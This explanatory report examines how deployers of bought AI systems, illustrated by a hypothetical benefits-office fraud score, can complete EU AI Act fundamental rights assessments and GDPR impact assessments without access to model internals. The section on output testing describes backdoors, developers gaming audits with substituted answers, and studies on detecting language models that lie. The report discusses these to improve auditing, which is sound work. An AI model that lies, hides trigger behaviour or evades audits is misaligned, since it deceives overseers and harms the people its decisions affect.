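# Can deployers and frontline users assess AI systems they cannot inspect?

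## What deployers are asked to judge and what they can see

An AI impact assessment is a written analysis of whom an AI system may harm, how, and what the responsible organisation will do about it. Organisations write one before they start using a system, and sometimes again during use. The method comes from environmental law. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) recounts that the US National Environmental Policy Act has required agencies since 1970 to document the choices behind a project and the reasons for them, and that lawmakers have since copied the method for privacy, policing and human rights. AI complicates this because the organisation that has to write the assessment has often bought the system and knows little about how the seller built it.

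EU law calls the seller of an AI system the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital, police force, ministry or employer. Within the deployer, the frontline user is the person who acts on the output, such as a doctor or a caseworker. Laws and professional rules now require deployers and frontline users to do much of the judging. The EU AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to make a fundamental rights impact assessment. Since 2018, EU data protection law has required a data protection impact assessment before risky processing of personal data. Canada's federal departments fill in a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some rules in medicine let an AI suggestion take effect only after a clinician has approved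 it.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office buys a system that scores claims for risk. The provider trained the system's model on past claims. For each new claim, the model returns a number from 0 to 100, meant to reflect how likely the claim is to contain an error or fraud. High-scoring claims go to a caseworker, who decides whether to investigate, and the office may hold back payment in the meantime. The provider keeps the training data, the code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the development records, which together are the system's internals.

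### Four degrees of access

What the office can find out depends on what it can access. With output access alone, it can run last year's claims through the system, for example, or change one field on a claim and see whether the score changes. Supplier documentation adds whatever the provider chooses to disclose about intended uses, test results and known weaknesses, often in a short summary called a model card. With the training data, the office could count how many past claims came from each region or age group and check who labelled them as fraudulent, and on what grounds. With the weights and code, an engineer could trace the model's calculations and search systematically for inputs that make it fail.

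*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access in terms that recur in the technical literature. Black-box access means seeing only a system's outputs, white-box access means seeing all of its weights and computations, and grey-box access covers the many partial views in between. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which includes documentation, source code, training data and the developer's test results.

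A deployer has less access than the provider in some respects but may have more in others. A buyer usually reads documentation before it can run anything, and once it runs the system it holds material that the provider may never see. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an enterprise that deploys another company's model has the logs, the prompts in use and the records of what an AI agent did, but not the weights or training data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the broader point that no single party sees everything, since a developer's staff have the deepest technical access while outside researchers and users observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. Caseworkers in the benefits office, for example, might notice within weeks that the score jumps whenever a claimant moves house, and the provider might never hear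 of it.

### Who can answer which question

The questions are now fairly standard. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a study for the privacy and data protection non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, drew on talks with more than 60 companies. Most of them collect similar basic information: the business goal, the system's capabilities and limits, how the developer obtained the training data and whether they are representative, intended and unintended uses, who operates the system, who is subject to its decisions, whether those people include vulnerable groups, and the conditions in which the system will run. Here are similar questions as the benefits office would meet them.

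| Question | Who can answer | What the answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does the score feed, and who makes it? | Deployer | Its own procedures |
| Whom does it affect, and who among them is vulnerable? | Deployer | Its own case records |
| What happens to a person after a wrong score? | Deployer, with its frontline users | Knowledge of daily practice |
| How often is the score wrong here, overall and by group? | Deployer, on a condition | Outputs, true outcomes and claimants' group membership |
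| What exactly did the model learn to predict, and why that? | Provider | Development records |
| Where did the training data come from, and which groups were under-represented? | Provider, or a company further up the supply chain | The data, or an honest description of them |
| What changed in the latest update? | Provider; the deployer can see only whether its own results moved | Version records |
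| How does the system behave on rare or hostile inputs? | Provider, or an outside tester with deep access | Weights and code |

Even full access to internals would not help with the first three rows, where the provider is the one missing information. It does not know that this office stops payment during an investigation, or that a claimant without savings may then miss a rent payment.

In the fourth row, the office sees every score but learns the truth only about claims that somebody investigates. Suppose it scores 10,000 claims, investigates the 500 highest and finds 200 with real errors. It then knows that two in five of those investigations were justified, but not how many of the other 9,500 claims were faulty, so it cannot say what share of the errors the score catches. To estimate that share, it would have to investigate a random sample of the low-scoring claims. If 300 such checks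 turned up 6 errors, the best estimate would be 190 missed errors and a catch rate of about half, but with so few errors found, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to about 410. For an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of claimants, the sample would include about 30 people and probably one error or none, which is far too few to compare groups, and the office may not record ethnicity at all. A deployer can therefore test a system on its own cases with known outcomes, which specialists call local validation, without inspecting the internals, but doing so takes investigators' time.

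Of the questions only the provider can answer, the least obvious is probably what the system was built to predict. Selbst gives the example of hiring software. It cannot directly measure whether someone is a good employee, so the developer has it predict something countable, such as sales figures, length of stay or performance reviews, and each choice produces different results across demographic groups. A fraud score has the same problem. If the labels in the training data record which claims investigators penalised in the past, the score partly reflects where investigators used to look. The office will struggle to discover this by comparing the score with its own investigators' findings, because those findings may be biased in the same way.

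### What tests on outputs can catch

Casper and colleagues give technical reasons against relying on outputs. A tester who can only query a system can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot prove that none exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Testers therefore try inputs that seem relevant to them and miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger, such as a backdoor (behaviour that somebody planted in training and that only a particular trigger sets off). They also cannot test components separately, so a filter on the output may hide what the underlying model would do. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers on the test cases alone. Methods that try to explain a decision by altering an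 input and observing the output often fail to identify what caused the decision.

Deeper access helps with some of this. A tester who has the weights can compute gradients, which measure how small changes in the input shift the result, and use them to search directly for inputs that cause failures. Auditors can also use outside-the-box material to decide what to test. If they learn that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training examples, they know which biases to look for.

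When Google lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs against outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output testing more carefully. It treats output access as the minimum for any informative audit and leaves open when an auditor should have more. Its main reason is that outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whatever its inner workings. This is a serious advantage for deployers, because a document may describe an older version of the system, while a test result comes from the version in use.

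*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) addresses this disagreement with measurements from simulated audits. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of the audited model they could see. The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, and the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes for it. For reasonably large auditors, going from a few queries to 100 cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, since the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

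That is only partly good news for the benefits office. The classifiers were tiny, with five input features, and used synthetic data. More importantly, a gap in average predictions, which can be calculated without the true outcomes, shows only whether one group receives higher scores than another. Checking whether the score *wrongly* flags one group more often requires the true outcomes, which extra queries don't supply.

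The second task had the opposite result. The developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions detected this no better than chance, scoring about 0.50 on AUROC, a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither more queries nor larger auditors helped. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and seeing layers of the model's internal calculation raised it by roughly another 0.11 in total.

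This is perhaps less of a problem for a deployer than for an outside auditor. In live use, the office acts on the answers the provider returns, so the errors it measures on real claims are real errors, whatever produced them. The danger is in demonstrations and trials before purchase, when the provider may know that it is being tested.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether auditors could tell when large language models were lying, which would matter if the office bought an assistant that answers claimants' letters. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one layer of the model's internals scored 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internals. But even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lie that the auditor had not trained on, so a right to inspect the model would not have guaranteed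 that the office could tell when it was lying.

### What suppliers tell their customers

Most deployers will never handle a model's weights or training data, so they depend heavily on what providers disclose. The broadest measure of this disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which each year scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms base their products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall came from a stricter index, in which 55 indicators were new and only 9 stayed the same. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

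The scores on individual topics matter more to a deployer than the average. Companies earned 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as size, languages and subject areas, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 31% for disclosing how they acquired the data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers. Every company did publish a change log, so a deployer can see that something has changed, but not how the change affects its own cases. Open weights do not solve the problem either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the models in question but averaged 30 points overall. IBM, however, scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues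 conclude that the differences reflect the priority each company gives to transparency, and a range from 14 to 95 is hard to explain otherwise.

The index counts public statements by makers of large models. A provider may tell a paying customer more in private, and a fraud score may come from a small firm that no index covers, so evidence from buyers is more relevant. Many of the companies that Berrick consulted had trouble getting the information they needed for their assessments. Some suppliers could not answer because the training data were too vast to describe, or because they had built on another company's model and knew little about it. Others withheld information for commercial reasons. Sometimes the supplier's contact was a salesperson or lawyer without the technical knowledge. Several companies said that suppliers had become more forthcoming in recent years, and one got further by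 pointing to its legal obligations and the supplier's reputation. Berrick does not report how many companies struggled, but the participants were largely members of a privacy organisation and included software and financial firms, so a municipal benefits office is unlikely to do better.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a factsheet of 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments puts to AI vendors. It draws on 39 completed factsheets and interviews with 19 people from governments and vendors. The answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that a buyer would need. Governments wanted the factsheet for risk assessment, while vendors often treated it as marketing or a low-risk formality. The coalition's own review mainly checked whether the answers were complete rather than accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues still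 think factsheets can be useful for starting a conversation between buyer and vendor. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports that vendors gave US cities performance figures based on the vendors' own private datasets, which made it difficult to compare products.

Specialists are not in a much better position than deployers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely if ever get access to training data, model internals or even basic documentation, and that developers decide what access to give them.

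### Finding out and changing behaviour

Although many boxes on the form must stay empty, Selbst distinguishes two aims it could serve. One is to make the people who build a system think through its effects early, while it is still easy to change. The other is to produce a record of decisions and reasons that courts, regulators and future lawmakers can use. Selbst expected the first aim to fail in many firms, because fear of liability and the pursuit of profit would reduce the exercise to compliance. Only firms with some sense of social obligation would design differently. The second aim had better prospects, since even imperfect compliance across an industry would teach policymakers something.

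Selbst was writing about private firms that assess systems they built themselves. A deployer, by contrast, cannot redesign the model, and another organisation holds many of the facts most worth recording. But the deployer does decide whether to buy the system, what score triggers an investigation, whether payments continue in the meantime, and how a claimant can complain. So the benefits office may learn nothing about the training data and still do some good, because staff who had to write down what happens to a wrongly flagged claimant decided to keep paying until the investigation ended. The office can just as easily receive an excellent factsheet from the provider and file it, while caseworkers carry on as before.

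A blank answer on the form can also be useful if the form goes to someone with the power to act on it. An office that cannot say where the training data came from has a procurement problem, but a regulator that receives the same blank from 200 offices knows what information to demand from the provider.

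## Fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, although many of its rules do not apply yet. Most of its duties for high-risk systems fall on providers, which must test and document a system before selling it. Article 27 also requires some deployers, the customers that use these systems, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Before first using a high-risk system, they must write down how that use could harm people's fundamental rights, such as the rights to non-discrimination, social assistance and an effective remedy, and send the result to a regulator.

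The Act's preamble justifies the duty by saying that harm comes from how an organisation uses a system as well as from its design, and that deployers know the context and the people affected better than a developer can. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include fundamental rights impact assessments. The European Parliament added them in 2023. Its version covered deployers of high-risk systems generally, gave bodies such as equality authorities six weeks to comment, and barred deployers from using a system if they could find no way to mitigate its risks. Negotiators dropped all three provisions from the final law. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the resulting duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

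### Who must assess, and when

*Article 27*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights of systems that fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes school admissions, hiring, public benefits, policing and border control. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as private clinics or schools. It also applies to banks and insurers when they use AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt.

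Many uses of high-risk AI do not require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A private company that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system but does not have to carry out an FRIA. A public hospital does not need one for software that reads scans if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 27 covers the uses listed in Annex III, not regulated products.

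The benefits office from the earlier example is a public body, and its fraud score probably counts as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. But the provider judges this first. If it concludes that its product only does preparatory work for a human decision, it can treat the product as not high-risk, unless the product profiles individuals. The provider must document its reasoning, which national authorities can request. The office has no such right, so it may have to argue with the provider about whether an impact assessment is required.

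The duty applies to the first use. Afterwards the deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any element has changed, but the law sets no review date. In "similar cases" the deployer may rely on a FRIA from an earlier project or on an impact assessment by the provider, though Article 27 does not define how similar the cases must be. Reusing an assessment spares a second benefits office from starting again, but it could also undermine the assessment's purpose. Two offices may buy the same scoring system, and one may stop payments during an investigation while the other continues them. The provider's assessment would apply equally to both offices and miss the difference that matters most to claimants.

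### The six elements

Article 27 lists six elements, (a) to (f), that every assessment must contain. The benefits office could supply most of the material itself.

| Element | What the office knows itself | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which it will use the system | Which decisions the score feeds and what follows from a high score | The intended purpose |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | Everything | Nothing |
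| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | Who its claimants are | Little or nothing |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to those people | What a wrong score does to a claimant | Error rates, known weaknesses, results by group |
| (e) Human oversight | Which caseworkers review scores, with what training and time | The oversight measures in the instructions for use |
| (f) What it will do if harm occurs | Complaints, back payments, who may switch the score off | Correction of the model itself |

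The provider's "intended purpose" in element (a) has a broad legal meaning. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the definition, which covers the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials. If a sales brochure describes a fraud detector but the instructions describe a tool for sorting the queue, the office has found a problem without access to the model.

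Element (d) is the hardest to complete. The deployer must identify specific risks of harm, "taking into account the information given by the provider". The office can describe how a missed payment affects a family, but it needs error rates to estimate how likely the system is to cause one and whether the risk is higher for some families than for others. Before first use, the office has no results of its own, so it can use the provider's figures or run a trial on past claims that somebody investigated.

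Element (e) requires only a description of the oversight, with no evidence that caseworkers catch errors. Studies of clinicians are informative on whether such oversight works. No element requires the office to consider whether it needs the system at all, or whether random checks would do the job with less harm. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) does include a test of necessity and proportionality, so an office that writes both documents has to address these questions, at least on paper.

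### What the provider hands over

Deployers get the provider's information mainly from the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires for every high-risk system. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, known circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, human oversight measures, required maintenance, and how to collect the system's logs. This would help a buyer in the benefits office's position, because a provider that leaves accuracy out of its instructions will break the law, whereas the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' research could treat a government factsheet as marketing.

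The wording of Article 13 is weaker where deployers most need help. The instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups of people, and information about the training data, only "when appropriate". The provider first decides when that is. A deployer that disagrees can ask again, buy from another provider, or complain to the authorities, but the article gives it no right to inspect anything.

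Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation that is much fuller than the information deployers receive. It includes the main design choices, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, how people labelled them, and signed test reports. A benefits office could use this documentation to see whether its fraud score predicts fraud or only past suspicion, but it is meant for national authorities and the bodies that certify products. Authorities can also obtain the training data and, if testing and documents prove insufficient, the source code.

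This division is defensible because providers have trade secrets, few municipal offices could understand a test log, and one competent regulator could read the file on behalf of hundreds of customers. But it works only if the regulator does read the file and the results reach the customers, and Article 27 creates no channel for passing them on.

A deployer gets more information and access if it legally becomes a provider, which happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or turns an ordinary AI system to a high-risk purpose. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out converting the system to high-risk use. Providers must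 also have written agreements with their model and component suppliers to get the information they need. These rules are based on the idea that an organisation cannot take responsibility for a system without documents and tests, but a deployer that uses the product as sold has no comparable right.

### Duties during use

Article 26 applies to all deployers of high-risk systems, including private employers that do not have to carry out an FRIA. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider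 and the relevant authority. They must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

For a deployer without access to the system's internals, these duties may be worth more than the assessment itself, because they produce evidence of how the system performs on the deployer's own cases. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. With the logs and the outcomes of its investigations, the benefits office could calculate how often high scores were wrong. But a claimant's appeal can easily take longer than six months, so the log may be gone by the time the office learns that a score was wrong. To learn from such errors, the office will have to keep logs beyond the minimum, and it will need a good legal reason for holding the personal data in them.

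The amending regulation removes one obstacle to comparing groups. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity or health, which is one reason an office may be unable to check whether its score treats ethnic groups differently. A new Article 4a lets deployers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. The deployer must restrict access, share the data with no other party and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so an office can choose not to check. It also does not solve the problem of small samples.

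The regulation also relaxed the duty of providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but no comparable requirement applies to the people who write the FRIA.

### Where the assessment goes

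After completing the assessment, a deployer must notify the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices AI products) and submit a completed template. Deployers may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons such as public security. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database.

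Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve, answer or read the assessment, and the deployer may start using the system after notifying the regulator. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers that breach Article 26, but the list of breaches that carry these fines omits Article 27. The 2026 regulation added an entry to that list but did not add Article 27. Except for the few deployers that the Commission's AI Office supervises, the consequences of a missing FRIA therefore depend on national law, and each member state decides whether and how far to fine its public bodies.

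Notification could still matter because a different article lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority for documents under the Act. The market surveillance authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body that received complaints about the benefits office could then read both the office's FRIA and the provider's technical documentation, whereas neither the office nor the provider would ordinarily have both.

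### What changed in 2026

The FRIA duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation that postponed it, along with the other rules for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027. Within Article 27, the regulation changed only paragraphs 4 and 5. Paragraph 4 previously provided that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. It now lets the deployer refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them in, and paragraph 5 requires the official template to allow this. These changes reduce duplicate writing, but they do not alter who must carry out an assessment, the six elements or the notification. The regulation also left Articles 13 and 26 unchanged.

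Its transitional rules have a larger effect. For high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble, the date that counts is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so later units of an unchanged design are also exempt. A bank could therefore start using an old credit-scoring product in 2029 without having to do a FRIA, if the provider had not significantly changed the design. How much retraining counts as a significant design change will probably be disputed. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so if the benefits office has already bought its fraud score, it may have nearly four years to write the assessment.

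### The Commission's draft template

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, announced a first draft of the questionnaire for deployers, prepared by the AI Office with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the six elements of Article 27. A draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers must carry out an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. The final version will become an online tool that deployers must use.

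Article 27 does not settle what a deployer should write when the provider has not answered, which is probably the most important practical question. A blank under element (d) could mean that the office never asked, that the provider refused, or that nobody knows. The regulator would need to warn the office in the first case, make a demand to the provider in the second, and seek an independent test in the third. The most informative entry would record the question, the date the office sent it to the provider, and the reply. The trial with real deployers should show how often such gaps occur, provided that the Commission includes some participants with unhelpful suppliers. Until January, deployers can also try to influence how the final form deals with the problem.

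### Methods already in use

Several organisations developed approaches to these assessments before the Commission published its draft template. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out key elements for a model template more than two years before that draft appeared. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, built a method on similar lines. For each right that a system might affect, the assessor rates the probability of harm, the exposure (how much of the relevant population it could reach), the gravity of the harm, and the effort victims would need to overcome it. Tables combine probability and exposure into a likelihood level, and gravity and effort into a severity level. Likelihood and severity together determine the risk level for that right, from low to very high. The assessor then chooses safeguards and repeats the rating.

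In October 2026 the authority released a free desktop program for this, which Rijo (2026) described for the trade press in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. For the benefits office, the right to social assistance would come first. Gravity is high if a wrongly flagged claimant loses a month's income, and effort is high if the claimant must go to court to get it back. Both ratings fall if the office decides to keep paying during investigations, and the office can judge all this from its own knowledge.

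Probability is harder to assess because the law requires the assessment before the system is used. In the earlier example, the score led to needless investigations of 300 of 10,000 claimants, or 3%, but the office could enter that figure only after some months of use. Without a trial or usable figures from the provider, an assessor will have to choose a level by judgement, and "medium" is a tempting choice. Because a guess and a measurement look the same on the finished form, any such method needs a note beside each rating giving the evidence for it.

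A related method appears in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers that is expressly not official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, uses no numerical scores and forbids averaging across rights. The ban on averaging is sensible because a fraud score might seriously affect social assistance but barely affect freedom of expression, and an average would make the severe problem look moderate.

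Others have focused on combining the FRIA with the DPIA. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, does this in a 64-page form that begins with the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. Completing a form of that length is likely to be a lot of work for a small office. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and is written particularly for public authorities.

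Researchers at Utrecht University developed a similar assessment, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), for the Dutch interior ministry, which published it in 2021. A later pilot applied it to 15 working government algorithms. A team of officials discusses why they want the algorithm, what data and techniques it uses, how staff will act on the output, and which rights it affects. For each right, they then ask how serious the interference is, whether the algorithm achieves its aim, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Unlike Article 27, FRAIA directly addresses whether the government should use the algorithm at all.

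The FRAIA also covers how the algorithm works in more detail than Article 27 requires, which suits a public body that built its own system or has a cooperative supplier. A buyer of a closed commercial product will struggle to answer those questions, but it will learn early what it doesn't know. The pilot covered only fifteen algorithms, and the bodies that took part were probably more willing than average. The pilot also cannot show whether the teams judged the risks correctly, because that would require comparing their judgments with what later happened to the people affected.

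### Are deployers ready?

The available evidence suggests that few organisations assess effects on fundamental rights unprompted. In December 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published a study based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts in Germany, Ireland and three other countries (FRA, 2025). None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. The sample is too small to give a rate for Europe, and nobody was yet required to write a FRIA. But organisations that agree to talk to a fundamental rights agency are unlikely to be the most careless, so structured assessment is probably rare among other organisations too.

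The agency concluded that self-assessment needs a strong regulator behind it, and called on the EU and its member states to give oversight authorities enough money, staff and technical support. In the same announcement, the agency's director, Sirpa Rautio, said of the wider political debate, "Simplifying regulation is welcome, but not at the expense of fundamental rights". The interviews ended before the Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and FRA did not address that proposal directly.

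EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, and ECNL both criticised the delay. Their objection is easy to understand from a claimant's position. Benefits offices, banks and police forces are already using these systems, and the delay gives them 16 more months without the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, or several years under the transitional rules. The delay also gives no reward to deployers that had prepared for 2026.

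EU lawmakers delayed the requirements because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, many countries had not yet set up their authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected. The draft FRIA template appeared three months after the original starting date. If the date had not moved, deployers would have had to submit the form before it existed, and some countries would have had no authority to receive it. The provider's duty to supply instructions for use also moved to December 2027. Without those instructions, deployers would have had to base element (d) on whatever the provider chose to disclose.

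These reasons justify postponing the notification and the parts that depend on the provider, but they are much weaker for the rest. The benefits office does not need a European standard to write down who its claimants are, what happens to them after a high score and how they can complain. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those elements, but they postponed the whole article.

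## Data protection impact assessments since 2018

Deployers do not have to assess effects on fundamental rights until December 2027, but many have had a similar duty since May 2018. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation starts a risky use of personal data. The organisation using a product, not its maker, has to write the DPIA, so the benefits office would have to assess its fraud score without seeing the model. Regulators and researchers have watched organisations carry out DPIAs for more than eight years, and their findings are probably the best available forecast of how the newer duty will work.

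### How a DPIA works

The GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to carry out an impact assessment when the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller is usually the deployer. Article 35 gives three examples of such processing: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators add their own lists. A benefits office that stops payments based on a fraud score very likely falls under the first example.

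Every DPIA must contain at least:

- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned
- the measures planned to deal with those risks

The office must also consult its data protection officer, an adviser whom public bodies and many companies have to appoint. Where appropriate, it must seek the views of claimants or their representatives. If the risk changes, it must review the assessment.

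Under Article 36, if the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, the deployer must consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing. The regulator then has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing. Breaches of Article 35 or 36 can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, although here too each member state can exempt its public bodies. On paper this is much stronger than the AI Act's duty to notify the regulator, but the deployer itself judges how much risk remains and so decides whether to consult the regulator.

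### What the supplier owes

Article 28 covers processors, the companies that handle personal data on a deployer's behalf, for example by hosting the software. The deployer's contract with a processor must require the processor to help with the DPIA, as far as it has the information. The processor must also show that it meets its obligations under the article and let the deployer audit it, a right the AI Act does not give deployers.

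However, the right concerns what the provider does with the deployer's data, including where it stores them, who can read them, which subcontractors receive them and how it protects them. Article 28 does not clearly entitle the benefits office to learn how the provider trained the fraud model or how often the model is wrong. If the office runs the software on its own servers and the provider never handles a claimant's file, the provider is not a processor and Article 28 does not apply.

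### Do organisations write them?

The most detailed evidence comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions and agencies. These bodies follow a separate regulation with almost the same DPIA rules, in force since December 2018. When the EDPS surveyed them in early 2020, it received 40 replies. Most respondents had not yet finished a DPIA, and only four had finished more than two. The EDPS received 17 finished DPIAs.

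The EDPS repeated the exercise in 2024 with 72 institutions. They had carried out 242 DPIAs since 2018, according to *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024), a presentation by the official in charge of the EDPS's audits. Three institutions had done more than 20 each, while 41 had done one or none. The exercise covered only administrative data and left out the police and judicial work of bodies such as Europol, where errors could do some of the worst harm.

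An institution may have no DPIA because it does no risky processing. García Sánchez saw no structural problem in how institutions recognised risks, but the 2020 documents give some reason for doubt. Institutions usually screen a project first against a list of warning signs, such as sensitive data or vulnerable people, and two or more signs normally lead to a full DPIA. One institution screened its monitoring of staff health during the Covid-19 pandemic and ticked only "sensitive data". It answered "no" on vulnerable people, although the records included the symptoms of staff members' households, which could include children. It also answered "no" on automated decisions with serious effects, although symptoms might automatically bar someone from the building. The institution gave no reasons for its answers because the template did not require any.

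Outside the EU institutions, the figures come from practitioners' own reports. In *Measuring Privacy Operations 2018*, a survey of nearly 500 privacy professionals, more respondents conducted DPIAs than any other kind of risk assessment. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29 responses that practitioners gave in March and April 2025. Eighteen respondents worked for organisations that had done more than ten DPIAs in the previous five years. The researchers recruited through professional networks and LinkedIn, so the respondents probably came from organisations that take DPIAs more seriously than most.

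The evidence is better on what finished DPIAs contain, because the EDPS read them. For the 2024 survey, it asked each institution for the two most recent DPIAs on which the institution had decided not to consult the EDPS, or ten each from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. It received 79. In 37 of them, the institution had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which is the purpose of a DPIA. Many had assessed information security instead, meaning the risk of a leak or a hack. Fifteen lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality. Most often, the institution had asked whether it needed the processing but not whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

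These failures had little to do with hidden technology. In 2020, the EDPS read several DPIAs on security cameras at buildings along possible routes of political demonstrations. Almost none mentioned that filming might discourage people from demonstrating. An institution can see that risk without technical documents from the camera maker, and it knows the building's location better than the maker does. Deployers are supposed to have the advantage on such questions, but here they mostly did not use it. Such omissions could carry over into fundamental rights impact assessments, since the AI Act now lets deployers copy parts of a DPIA into them.

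### Do they write them in time?

The law requires the DPIA to be done before processing starts. Neither the EDPS's two surveys nor the practitioner survey produced a figure for how many DPIAs met that deadline. The evidence is participants' recollections, and much of it is old.

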